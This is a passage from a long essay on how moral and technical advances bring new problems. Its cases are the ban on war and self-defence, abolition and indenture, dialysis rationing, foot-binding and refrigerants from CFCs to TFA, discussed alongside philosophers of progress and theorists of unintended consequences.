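The rate barely changed after the Pact and then fell by more than three quarters. The reviewer thinks this points to nuclear deterrence, international institutions and other causes. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* finds a different problem in the same data. The area conquered per decade was already falling after the 1890s, but an average for 1816 to 1928 hides this.

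Hathaway and Shapiro can answer the criticism about 1948. Reviews in History, although unconvinced by the book, reports their view that the states that signed the Pact had provided nothing to replace war, and that lawyers and governments supplied a replacement only after 1945. This is plausible, but it makes the Pact only one part of the cause. Nuclear weapons, the United Nations, American power and the end of European empires all arrived within about twenty years of one another, and their effects are hard to separate because we have only one history to study.

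Fewer conquests do not necessarily mean less war. In *Is War in Decline?* Fazal concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945, but not necessarily war in general. She thinks international norms have mainly changed how states talk about war and present it. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves suggest that the end of conquest had a downside, because weak states that stronger neighbours would once have absorbed now survive, and some fall into civil war.

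### May a state kill to defend itself?

The legal disputes all assume that a state under attack may kill its attackers. The philosopher David Rodin questioned this in *War and Self-Defense* (2002). People usually explain a nation's right to fight by comparing it with a person's right to kill an attacker to prevent death or a comparably serious harm. Rodin imagines a bloodless invader, an army that wants only to take over a country's territory or government and will kill nobody unless the inhabitants resist. He argues that the defenders could save every life by giving way, so saving lives cannot justify fighting the invader.

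Defenders of the traditional view can say that the state has its own right of self-defence because it protects the shared life of its citizens. Rodin replies that some states protect nothing worth having, yet international law gives every state the same right. He thinks force against an aggressor would make better sense as law enforcement, but this would require an impartial authority above states.

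One reply to Rodin compares the invader with a robber who says "your money or your life". The robber's threat is also conditional, but victims who refuse to pay keep the right to defend themselves when the robber draws a knife. The comparison shows that a conditional threat can justify defence, but not that people may provoke an attack to keep a wallet they could safely hand over. The case for resisting the invader therefore depends largely on how serious a loss political independence is. For one person it may be less serious than death, but an invader takes it from millions of people at once.

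Defenders also cannot know that an invasion will stay bloodless. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in 1940, with few deaths, and three years later the occupiers tried to deport the country's Jews. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little fighting and invaded the rest of Ukraine eight years later. Rodin's argument is strongest against a state that would rather sacrifice its people than accept a change of sovereignty, and it leaves more room for resistance when the invader's later intentions are unclear.

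Jeff McMahan raised a different problem in *Killing in War* (2009), which disputes Michael Walzer's claim in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whoever started the war, because each is a danger to the other. If a guard shoots at an armed bank robber, McMahan argues, the robber cannot claim self-defence if he shoots back, because the guard has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed. By the same reasoning, soldiers who defend their country against aggression are not legitimate targets, and an invading soldier who kills them does wrong, although ignorance or conscription may excuse him.

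This is Khachatryan's point about states, applied to individuals. The ban on war makes that point harder to avoid. When both sides could lawfully fight, treating their soldiers as equals seemed natural. Once aggression was a crime, people could ask why the soldiers who carry it out may lawfully kill. The Allied judges at Nuremberg convicted leaders of waging aggressive war but did not treat ordinary soldiers as guilty of it.

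Walzer replied in 2006 that McMahan describes what responsibility in war would look like if war were a peacetime activity. Soldiers act together, under orders, with little chance to judge their government's reasons, and moral rules for war must fit those conditions. McMahan partly agrees where the law is concerned. Nearly all soldiers believe their own side is in the right, so if the law gave only the just side a right to kill, both sides would claim it, as opposing governments have both claimed self-defence under Article 51.

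### Killing in a world without war

Deutsch thinks people can end war. Ending it would not change what justifies killing an attacker, because that does not depend on how common attacks are. Someone facing a murderer in a peaceful town has as much right to resist as someone facing one in a violent town. Defensive killing might become harder to justify to others, partly because people who had never seen a war might find any killing intolerable, but that would be a change in people's reactions.

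Institutions would make more of a difference. Defensive killing has to be necessary, and someone who can call the police and wait safely usually has no need to kill. If a reliable international force protected states, a state would find it harder to justify shooting before help arrived. Rodin's law-enforcement model would then have the authority it lacks today. Soldiers could also no longer plausibly believe that invasion was normal, so invaders would have fewer excuses and killing them would be easier to justify.

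Striking first would become much harder to justify if real attacks became rare, because a larger share of warnings would be false. Suppose an intelligence service gives warning in 90 percent of crises in which an enemy is about to attack, and wrongly gives warning in 5 percent of the others. If 50 of every 100 crises lead to an attack, the service will give about 45 correct warnings and 2.5 false ones, so about 95 percent of its warnings will be right. If only 2 in 100 do, it will give 1.8 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones, and only about 27 percent will be right. Evidence that justified a first strike when attacks were common would therefore no longer be enough once they were rare, and a government could make up for this only by getting better evidence or waiting longer.

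### How much of the problem is new

The ban raised new questions, such as what counts as an "armed attack" under Article 51 and when Security Council action ends a state's right to defend itself. Governments have practical reasons to answer them. In 2026 Spain and, at least initially, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal. In 1900, before the ban, a British minister had no such reason to refuse an ally.

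The debate over soldiers is mostly about a problem that the ban exposed rather than created. Centuries before the Pact, theologians argued about whether soldiers may fight in an unjust war, and the ban made the question more pressing. Rodin's question is similar. People could always ask whether independence was worth killing for, but they had less need to when states were allowed to fight for much less.

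The ban on war has led states to make false claims of self-defence and to fight wars without declaring them, much as penicillin led to resistant bacteria, although governments, unlike bacteria, can foresee the effects of what they do. There is also some sign that standards have shifted. Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871 without losing its place among the respectable powers, whereas in 2014 a hundred states voted in the UN General Assembly to reject Russia's annexation of Crimea. The shift seems to come mainly from the ban itself, and only partly from conquest having become rare.

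The suffering that war causes is old. The UN special rapporteurs (2026) wrote to the American government about reports that the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, had killed at least 168 people on the first day of the war. The families of the dead have the same problem as the victims of earlier bombings, whichever article of the Charter the governments cited. Quarrels about who started a war are also old, as Lincoln's demand shows. The legal questions are new, but a displaced problem drives much of the quarrel.

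The ban resembled a discovery in one respect, because accepting it made new questions possible. But unlike chemists, who cannot change the structure of penicillin by making claims about it, states can gradually change what a rule means by repeating a claim that others leave unanswered. Those with the strongest interest in the answer therefore help to decide it. A court that every state had to obey would reduce this problem but not end it, because judges would still face cases that the people who wrote the rule had not imagined.

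The dispute over self-defence is a real drawback of the ban, but it is easy to overestimate. Governments needed no pretext for war before 1928, so being able to offer a bad one gives them no new freedom. The exception is when the law itself draws more fighters into a war, as with the American claim to be defending South Vietnam. The Nation's *When the World Tried to Outlaw War* raises the concern that a duty to stop aggression may turn small wars into global ones. The ban's benefits could also be large. If conquests had continued at the rate of 1.15 a year after 1948, there would have been about 59 more of them by 2014. Even if the ban deserves credit for only a tenth of the difference, it prevented about six conquests. It has probably left the world better off, although this depends on its share of the credit, which nobody has managed to measure.

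## Other moral advances and the problems that followed

Governments outlawed war but kept most of their reasons for fighting, which led to much of the dispute over self-defence. Similarly, plantation owners still wanted cheap labour after Britain abolished slavery. Long-term kidney dialysis was different, because nobody wanted people to keep dying of kidney failure.

### Abolition, apprenticeship and indenture

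The philosophers Buchanan and Powell put British abolition first in their list of moral gains in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They accept that economic interests may have played a part, but argue that abolition also took moral appeals against powerful interests. The Slavery Abolition Act, which Parliament passed in 1833, took effect on 1 August 1834 for about 800,000 enslaved people in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape. The government paid their owners £20 million, about 40 percent of its yearly spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing.

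They did not become free that day either. Everyone aged six or over became an "apprentice" and had to keep working for the same owner, unpaid, for up to 45 hours a week. The Act set apprenticeship to end in 1840 for field workers and 1838 for others. Owners could no longer flog workers themselves, but magistrates could order floggings for men, and jailers put both men and women on treadmills. Apprenticeship was avoidable, since Antigua and Bermuda freed everyone at once. After abolitionists campaigned against it, the other Caribbean colonies ended it for all apprentices in 1838.

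Apprenticeship was a displaced problem. Enslaved people had wanted to stop working for others under threat of punishment, but most of them kept doing so on the same estates for four more years.

Many freed people then left the plantations, and Jamaica's sugar production fell by roughly half. Planters looked for workers in India, where planters in Mauritius had begun recruiting by 1834. Recruits signed contracts, usually for five years at a fixed wage, and could go to prison for staying away from work. After reports of abuse, the government in India stopped the traffic in 1839, but it reopened the route to Mauritius in 1842 and to the Caribbean soon afterwards. By the time recruitment ended in 1917, more than a million Indians had gone to British colonies under these contracts, including about 450,000 to Mauritius, 240,000 to British Guiana and 144,000 to Trinidad. In the sailing season of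 1856–57, about 17 percent of those who left Calcutta for the Caribbean died on the way.

In 1840 the colonial secretary, Lord John Russell, feared that indenture would become "a new system of slavery", and the historian Hugh Tinker used the phrase as the title of a 1974 book. Other historians, such as David Northrup, stress how indenture differed from slavery. Indentured workers earned wages, their contracts ended, and their children were born free. Many were escaping debt or famine, and roughly a third went home.

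Indenture was partly a displaced problem and partly a new one. Prison for leaving an employer was a milder form of the compulsion used under slavery. But for Indians whom recruiters deceived, or who died at sea, indenture was a side effect of abolition, because planters who still had slaves would probably not have sent for them. Indenture also raised the question of what makes a labour contract free. This question did not arise for slaves, who had agreed to nothing, but it still arises when governments tie a migrant's visa to one employer.

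People now also disagree about what counts as slavery. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines it as exercising "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership" over a person. When slavery was legal, a bill of sale could settle whether someone was a slave, but now that nobody can legally own a person, courts have to decide which kinds of control are equivalent to ownership.

The International Labour Organization and two partner organizations estimated in 2022 that 50 million people were living in "modern slavery", 28 million of them in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. Critics object that including forced marriage stretches the word too far, while supporters reply that a wife who cannot refuse or leave is under much the same control as a slave. Concept creep may explain part of the 50 million figure. In *Moral Teleology*, a book defending the idea that history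 tends towards moral improvement, Sauer argues that moral standards become stricter faster than behaviour improves. But stricter standards cannot account for all of the 28 million, since governments agreed on a definition of forced labour in 1930. Most of these people have an old problem that abolition did not solve, and the new problem is mainly the legal question of what to call it.

### Choosing who gets a kidney machine

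People whose kidneys fail completely usually die within weeks unless something else cleans their blood. In 1943 the Dutch doctor Willem Kolff built a machine that could do this, but each treatment meant cutting into an artery and a vein, and surgeons soon ran out of places to cut. Doctors could therefore use it only for patients whose kidneys were likely to recover. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, joined an artery and a vein in a patient's forearm with a Teflon tube that stayed in place between treatments, so staff could connect the patient to the machine as often as necessary. Scribner's first long-term patient, Clyde Shields, lived for another eleven years.

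Dialysis cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and a centre that opened in Seattle in 1962 had room for only a few. Doctors first ruled out applicants for medical reasons. A committee of seven anonymous citizens, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, then chose among the rest. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* that year that the committee considered applicants' income, education, job, emotional stability and number of dependants. The psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier concluded in 1968 that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", since the committee favoured people who lived as its members did.

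The committee had to decide who should get long-term dialysis, a question that could not arise before the treatment existed. The applicants it turned down died, as they would have in 1959, but in 1959 nobody had decided that someone else deserved to live more than they did. Scribner's invention left these patients medically no worse off, but they had a complaint about fairness that earlier patients could not have had.

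Congress removed the need for such committees in 1972 by extending Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure. About 10,000 Americans were on dialysis when the coverage began in 1973, and more than half a million are now. In 2019, people with kidney failure made up about 1 percent of those in traditional Medicare but accounted for about 7 percent of its spending, about $37 billion.

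This cost is a side effect of the law, but it is also the old problem of scarcity in another form. Money that pays for dialysis cannot pay for anything else, so Congress replaced a choice between patients in Seattle with a choice across all public spending. People who go without some other treatment as a result will never know that they lost out to dialysis. Still, patients no longer have to show that their lives are worth saving, which is what made the committee so objectionable.

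Once Medicare paid for nearly everyone's dialysis, doctors also had to ask when it does any good. Kurella Tamura and colleagues (2009) followed 3,702 American nursing-home residents who had started dialysis. Within a year, 58 percent had died, and only 13 percent could still do as much for themselves as before. The study had no comparison group without dialysis, so we can't conclude from these figures that dialysis was useless, but they explain why some patients decline it. In much of the world, the earlier problem remains. According to Liyanage and colleagues (2015), about 2.6 million people received dialysis or a transplant in 2010, and at least 2.3 million more may have died because they could get neither.

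The mechanical ventilator raised the question of whether a patient dies when the brain stops working or when the heart does. Before ventilators, doctors had little reason to ask, because a patient whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and the heart soon stopped too. A ventilator can keep the heart beating for days or longer after the brain has permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead, partly to relieve the burden on families and hospitals and partly because surgeons needed organs for transplants. Most countries have adopted some version of this, but families sometimes refuse to accept that a warm body with a pulse is dead, and philosophers still disagree about whether they are wrong.

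### Dewey, Kitcher and Jaeggi on moral progress

The history of dialysis fits a pattern that the American philosopher John Dewey described in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He wrote that however well people resolve their present difficulties, problems will return "in a new form or on a different plane". He reasoned that success changes the situation in which people act, and they cannot learn exactly what to do in the new situation from their experience of the old one. In 1972 Congress had experience of a shortage of kidney machines, but not of a programme that would one day treat half a million people, many of them old and frail.

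Dewey ridiculed the idea that each achievement subtracts a fixed amount from the work that remains. He thought progress makes life more complicated and less stable because it gives people more wants and more ways to satisfy them. Anyone who wants final peace, in his view, should give up desire, as the Stoics advised. But he thought the added difficulties should discourage only those who measure progress by its distance from perfection. People can recognize improvement without that standard, just as a doctor can see that a patient is recovering without a picture of perfect health.

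He adds that "every important satisfaction of an old want creates a new one". He supports this universal claim with general observations about human life, not with an argument that exceptions are impossible. He also does not distinguish new problems from displaced ones. A problem that comes back "in a new form" may be the old one, as apprenticeship was.

Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, develops Dewey's idea with the examples of abolition, wider opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He calls moral progress "progress from rather than progress to", meaning that people make it by overcoming the problems they have rather than by approaching an ideal. He distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which the people in power ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed have accepted the prevailing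 view of themselves and do not complain.

Kitcher thinks past progress was needlessly slow, and he proposes a better method. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes it as a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected, among participants who are open to one another's needs and feelings. When Parliament abolished slavery, it negotiated with the slave owners, who got compensation and apprenticeship, but not with the enslaved, who could have told it what apprenticeship would be like. If the enslaved had taken part, the Act might have caused fewer problems. This suggests that some of the problems that follow moral advances come from excluding affected people when designing the solution, rather than from the nature of progress.

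According to Justice Everywhere, Kitcher regards the moral project as open-ended and expects people to continue it for as long as they exist. This does not imply that each solution must bring a new problem. People who run out of a burning house are moving away from a problem without heading for any particular goal, and once they are outside, that problem is over. Kitcher's account would be just as true if people one day ran out of moral problems.

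The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi comes closer to the claim that they never will. In *Progress and Regression* she writes that solutions usually create new problems, particularly in complex situations. She therefore judges a change by how people deal with problems and not by how many remain. If a farming society goes hungry because the rains have failed, its hunger is what she calls a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, its inability to learn is a second-order problem. She thinks social progress takes place at this second level, where a solution succeeds if it leaves people better able to handle what comes next. Regression, in her terms, is a blockage in this learning.

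By this standard, British abolition did moderately well. Abolitionists had learned how to organize a public campaign and needed only four years to end apprenticeship. Officials later investigated deaths on the emigrant ships and tightened the rules. But the government still let planters use prison to keep workers on their estates, which suggests that it had learned more about slavery than about forced labour in general. The Medicare law solved the Seattle committee's problem without making Americans much better at similar choices. It covered people of almost any age whose kidneys were failing, but did not do the same for people with failing hearts.

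### What the problem-solving account leaves out

Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, objects that Kitcher and Jaeggi rely on values they do not admit to. Some Hindu widows accepted suttee, the custom of burning themselves on their husbands' funeral pyres, as a sacred duty. Widows who accept it do not complain, so Kitcher's first kind of problem does not arise, and their society shows no sign of the crisis that Jaeggi looks for. Kitcher can answer that his method includes regularly reviewing the roles and ideals that a society assigns to different groups, but the reviewers must already believe that a widow's life matters as much as a man's.

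The same difficulty affects solutions. A dictatorship can end a protest by negotiating or by sending the protesters to camps. Wilkinson argues that Kitcher can reject the camps only because his ideal conversation requires participants to treat one another as equals, a moral principle that does not itself come from the conversation.

This is a good objection to the idea that problem-solving can replace moral values, but a much weaker one to the idea that solutions bring new problems. Someone can accept equality as a basic value, use it to identify problems, and still find that solving them leads to others. The definition of a problem as a state of affairs that someone has reason to change also depends on such values, because it implies that widows had a problem whether or not they saw it.

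Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, argues that acting on one value often means neglecting another, so the same choice brings both a gain and a loss. Heng criticizes the account of moral history as people noticing and correcting violations of liberal values, such as freedom and equality, because it overlooks these conflicts. The main example, which draws on the historian Samuel Moyn, is the human rights movement since the 1970s. Its leaders concentrated on giving everyone enough food, housing and health care, and did little about the gap between rich and poor. Heng thinks this was more than an oversight, because the economic growth that pays for basic needs often depends on private investment and open markets, which tend to increase inequality. China's move to a market economy raised incomes but widened the gap, and in a poor country, putting equality first might keep most people poor.

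Dialysis fits this description well. Congress acted on the belief that nobody should die for lack of money, and so gave less weight to spending public money where it does the most good. No law could have fully satisfied both principles. Such a loss is a side effect of the solution's aim, not of poor design, so a more inclusive discussion would not remove it.

Heng shows that such conflicts are common, but not that every advance involves one. Ending apprenticeship early took at most two years of unpaid labour from planters who had already received compensation, and it is hard to see what value worth protecting suffered. Buchanan and Powell argue more cautiously that an improvement in one area may bring a loss in another, and that there may be no way to tell whether the gain outweighs the loss. In that case, people can say that a particular practice has improved, but not that the society as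 a whole has.

Other critics might say that some moral questions have been settled for good. Ruiz de Lira (2024), in *Moral Progress*, argues that the wrongness of slavery is unusually secure because every plausible moral theory condemns it. If someone refuted utilitarianism, the view that right actions produce the most well-being, other theories would still give people reasons to reject slavery. Scientific conclusions are similarly secure when several independent measurements agree. Wilkinson likewise holds that institutions can fail to live up to a moral breakthrough but that people cannot undo it. Abolition is less secure in practice, as Nazi Germany showed when it forced millions of foreigners and prisoners to work for it.

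So the question of whether one person may own another seems closed, but closing it raised the question of what control short of legal ownership amounts to slavery. The same thing happened with war, because people who still have strong motives to continue a banned practice find something just outside the ban, and others then have to decide whether it counts as the same practice.

### An advance that left no problem behind

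An exception might be a reform that ended a clearly defined practice and left nobody wanting to bring it back. The end of the cruellest punishments, which Buchanan and Powell also list, is a possibility. Until 1790, English law punished women by burning them for certain crimes, including counterfeiting coins, for which men were hanged. Parliament then replaced burning with hanging. Since then, nobody has disputed what counts as burning, and no official has needed a substitute for it. But the reform solved very little, because the executioner had usually strangled the woman before lighting the fire, and women convicted of these crimes could still be put to death.

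Foot-binding in China is a much better candidate. For centuries mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the foot and wrapped them tightly to keep the feet small. This caused severe pain and often lasting disability. Heng notes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's explanation that a concern for national honour drove the campaign against it. Reformers also used associations whose member families promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Ding county, south of Beijing, about 99 percent of girls had bound feet in 1889, and almost none did by 1919.

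The pledges worked because most mothers bound their daughters' feet only so that the girls could marry. Once enough families had promised to accept natural feet, mothers no longer had a reason to do it. Planters after 1834 and governments after 1928 still had their old motives. Foot-binding was also easy to recognize, and nobody needed an exception to the rule against it, so no dispute arose like the one over self-defence.

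The campaign against footbinding did harm some women. In some provinces inspectors fined women whose feet were already bound, or forced them to remove the wrappings, which could be as painful for an adult as leaving them on. Women who had once been admired for their feet were later treated as backward. This new moral problem was a side effect of the reform, but it ended as those women died.

The end of foot-binding therefore shows that a large moral advance can leave no new problems behind, at least none that anyone has noticed in about a century, though it does not show that an advance can avoid new problems altogether. Parents went on arranging marriages and daughters still had little say in them, but the end of foot-binding did not cause these problems, and people had reason to change them long before. Someone might argue that the campaign made them more visible and so count them as exposed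 problems, but Chinese reformers were already attacking arranged marriage for other reasons.

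## Whether the new problems are smaller than the old ones

Optimists and pessimists about progress can agree that solutions usually bring new problems but disagree about whether the new ones tend to be smaller. The reformers who ended foot-binding harmed some women whose feet were already bound but spared later generations of girls, and hardly anyone would call that a bad exchange. Refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of refrigerators and air conditioners, are a good case to check because manufacturers have replaced them several times and scientists have measured much of the damage.

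### From poisonous gases to "forever chemicals"

In the 1920s most refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, ammonia and methyl chloride can burn, and the pump seals leaked. Methyl chloride killed at least ten people in Chicago in 1928 and 1929. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard spent several years designing a refrigerator with no moving parts after reading about a Berlin family killed by leaking refrigerant.

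Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, looked for a gas that would not burn or poison anyone, and settled on a chlorofluorocarbon now called CFC-12. In 1930 he demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later put CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

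Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is free again at the end of the cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The stability that made CFC-12 safe in a kitchen also allowed it to reach the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in that layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit CFCs.

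Manufacturers turned first to HCFCs, which destroy less ozone, and then to HFCs, which contain no chlorine and destroy practically none. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut them too. Carmakers were already switching to HFO-1234yf, which lasts only about twelve days in the air. According to the University of Bristol's *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe*, almost all new cars since 2017 have contained it. HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which hardly breaks down any further.

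| Gas | Ozone loss per kg (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per kg over 100 years (CO₂ = 1) | TFA formed per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 0 | about 0 | none |
| CFC-12 | 0.73 to 1 | about 12,500 | none |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,530 | about 0.1 kg |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 kg |

*ODP values* (2016) lists both ozone figures for CFC-12, a 2014 scientific estimate and the value that the Montreal Protocol uses. The warming figures come from the UN climate panel's 2021 report. EFCTC, the refrigerant makers' association, reproduces those for the two newest gases in *Learn About Selecting and Using GWP values for Refrigerants* (2021) and *Fluorocarbon Molecules environmental properties and main applications* (2024). The last column follows from the share of each gas's molecules that turn into TFA, which is all of them for HFO-1234yf. For HFC-134a, *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition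 of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) gives a share of about 9 percent. The oldest gas in the table does best on all three measures because they don't cover the kinds of danger it poses.

### Whether harm fell at each step

The change to CFCs made refrigerators safer for the families who owned them, but it increased the danger to the world as a whole. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Leaks from earlier refrigerators never killed people on that scale. CFCs also made refrigeration cheaper and more common, but engineers could have achieved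 some of that benefit with better seals.

Replacing CFCs reduced the harm. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the Montreal Protocol, says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Progress is uneven from year to year, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

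Refrigerants were already warming the climate before HFCs replaced CFCs, and a kilogram of CFC-12 causes about eight times as much warming as a kilogram of HFC-134a. The change to HFCs made the problem smaller but more noticeable, and people often describe the warming from HFCs as a consequence of saving the ozone layer. Total warming also depends on how much gas people use, and demand for cooling keeps growing. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked only in 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Factories also produce HFC-23 as a by-product. It warms the climate even more than CFC-12, and scientists find more of it in the air than the emissions governments report can explain. Governments discussed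 the discrepancy in November 2026 and asked for more research.

HFOs make the comparison harder, because per kilogram the warming falls about three-thousandfold while the TFA rises tenfold. Holland, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *TFA generation and deposition over Europe may currently see a greater influence*, estimate that the world emits 22 times as much HFC-134a as HFO-1234yf, yet HFO-1234yf already produces 26 to 75 percent as much TFA. The figures in the table give a similar answer, since ten times the TFA per kilogram, divided by 22, is about 45 percent. Over Europe, HFO-1234yf is already the larger source, because it breaks down close to the cars that leak it, whereas HFC-134a lasts for years and spreads around the world.

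Even without HFOs, the amount of TFA reaching the ground from CFC replacements and anaesthetic gases rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 tonnes in 2022, according to Hart and colleagues. Some pesticides also break down into TFA. *Toxic 'forever chemical' found in almost all rivers and groundwaters tested* (Hosea and O'Donnell, 2026) reports how widespread TFA now is in England.

Whether TFA does any harm at these levels is uncertain. A chapter of the 2022 international ozone assessment, on the website of the US atmospheric agency NOAA (2022), predicted no environmental harm for the next few decades. Regulators have since become more cautious. In June 2026 the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, very persistent and very mobile, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification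 of forever chemical TFA* (2026). The European Commission has not yet acted on this. *Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) in food* (2026), from Germany's risk-assessment institute, BfR, explains that the evidence of reproductive harm comes only from animals given far more TFA than the environment contains. In July the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the daily intake it considers safe from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, citing effects on a thyroid hormone.

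A person weighing 70 kilograms can therefore take in about one milligram of TFA a day. Someone who drinks two litres of water a day would reach this limit if the water contained 490 micrograms per litre. Rain collected in Germany in 2018 and 2019 averaged about a third of a microgram per litre, roughly 1,500 times less. TFA from refrigerants doubled about every thirteen years between 2000 and 2022, and at that rate the rain would take almost 140 years to reach the limit. But people could reach it sooner, because crops absorb TFA and some groundwater contains much more than rain does. The limit may also fall again.

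On present evidence, the change to HFOs reduced the harm. This conclusion is weaker than the one about HFCs, because if it is wrong, nobody has a practical way to remove TFA from the world's water. The European Chemicals Agency is also assessing a restriction on about 10,000 related compounds, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expects the agency's final opinion by the end of 2026. *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on 'forever chemicals'*, from the campaign group EIA, reports that the agency's risk committee considers no level of emissions of such persistent substances safe.

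If governments do restrict HFOs, some manufacturers may return to the kinds of refrigerants used before CFCs. The German Environment Agency's *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance* lists hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air as alternatives already on sale. Most new household refrigerators contain isobutane, a flammable gas that chemists knew long before Midgley. A few dozen grams in a well-sealed circuit pose little danger. Engineers solved the original problem largely by learning to contain the gases, so the switch to CFCs was not inevitable.

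### Why some writers expect things to get worse

The sociologist Robert Merton asked in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) why people who act deliberately so often get results they did not expect. His most obvious explanation is ignorance, some of which is reasonable because people don't have time to find out everything before they act. They also make errors, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. Sometimes they want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider the others, or feel that their values oblige them to act whatever the consequences. Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. Merton's example is Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, which encouraged them to organize and so helped prevent this.

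Ignorance explains why Midgley did not foresee the ozone hole. Immediate interest better explains why DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, opposed controls until 1986, twelve years after Molina and Rowland's paper. More research can reduce ignorance but does little to counter immediate interest. But Merton's argument does not imply that consequences get worse, and he warned against assuming that unforeseen results are always unwelcome. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, few intended the large reduction in global warming it also brought.

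Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, offered a stronger reason for pessimism in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted the "tame" problems of chess or chemistry, where people can tell when they have finished, with the "wicked" problems of public policy. Planners cannot describe poverty without implying a solution. If they call it a lack of income, they will propose payments, and if they call it a lack of skills, they will propose training. They stop work when they run out of time, money or patience. They cannot experiment freely, because a motorway changes people's lives irreversibly once it is built. Its effects continue indefinitely, so nobody can make a final judgement about whether it did more good than harm. Rittel and Webber thought that society could at best "re-solve" such problems again and again.

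If this is right, there may be no definite answer to whether new problems are smaller. But the point applies to optimists and pessimists alike, since effects nobody has yet seen may be good or bad. The refrigerant case also suggests that some problems become tamer. Governments could not agree in 1974 on whether CFCs were a danger, but they now have a measured quantity of chlorine in the stratosphere and a date by which it should be low enough.

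Other writers focus on how the kind of problem changes. The historian Edward Tenner, in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), describes "revenge effects", in which a technology undermines its own purpose. Air conditioning on underground trains cools the passengers but heats the platforms where others are waiting. He also thinks technology tends to replace sudden disasters with slow, persistent troubles that need constant attention. Refrigerants fit this pattern. Sulphur dioxide could kill a family overnight, CFCs thinned the ozone layer over decades, and TFA accumulates with no obvious victims.

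A slow problem can still be a large one, because it can affect far more people than a sudden one. People have more time to respond to it, but they are also more likely to miss it. Newspapers reported the deaths in Chicago within days, whereas 44 years passed between Midgley's demonstration and the discovery that CFCs threatened ozone.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck built a theory around such hazards in *Risk Society* (1986, English edition 1992). Industrial societies used to argue mainly about how to share out wealth, he thought, but as they grow richer they argue more about how to share out the dangers of producing it. People cannot see or smell these dangers, so they depend on experts to know what they are exposed to. The dangers cross borders and affect the unborn, and it is often impossible to prove which company caused which illness. A resident near an English river who learns that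 it contains TFA is in this position. Beck's theory explains why such risks get so much public attention, but that attention is poor evidence of how large they are. In West Germany, life expectancy rose by about seven years for men and ten for women between 1950 and 1986. People may worry more about chemicals partly because fewer of them die of tuberculosis, which would mean that their standard has shifted.

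### Tainter on the rising cost of solutions

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter thinks the main danger is the amount of resources that solutions use up. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists, rules or machines. The first additions bring large benefits because people choose the most efficient ones first. Later ones use more resources and achieve less, much like the falling research productivity that economists have measured. Eventually the society has too little in reserve to cope with a bad harvest or an invasion, and many people find they would be better off without it. Tainter explains the end of the western Roman Empire this way. Its emperors met each crisis with a larger army and heavier taxes, until some peasants abandoned their land.

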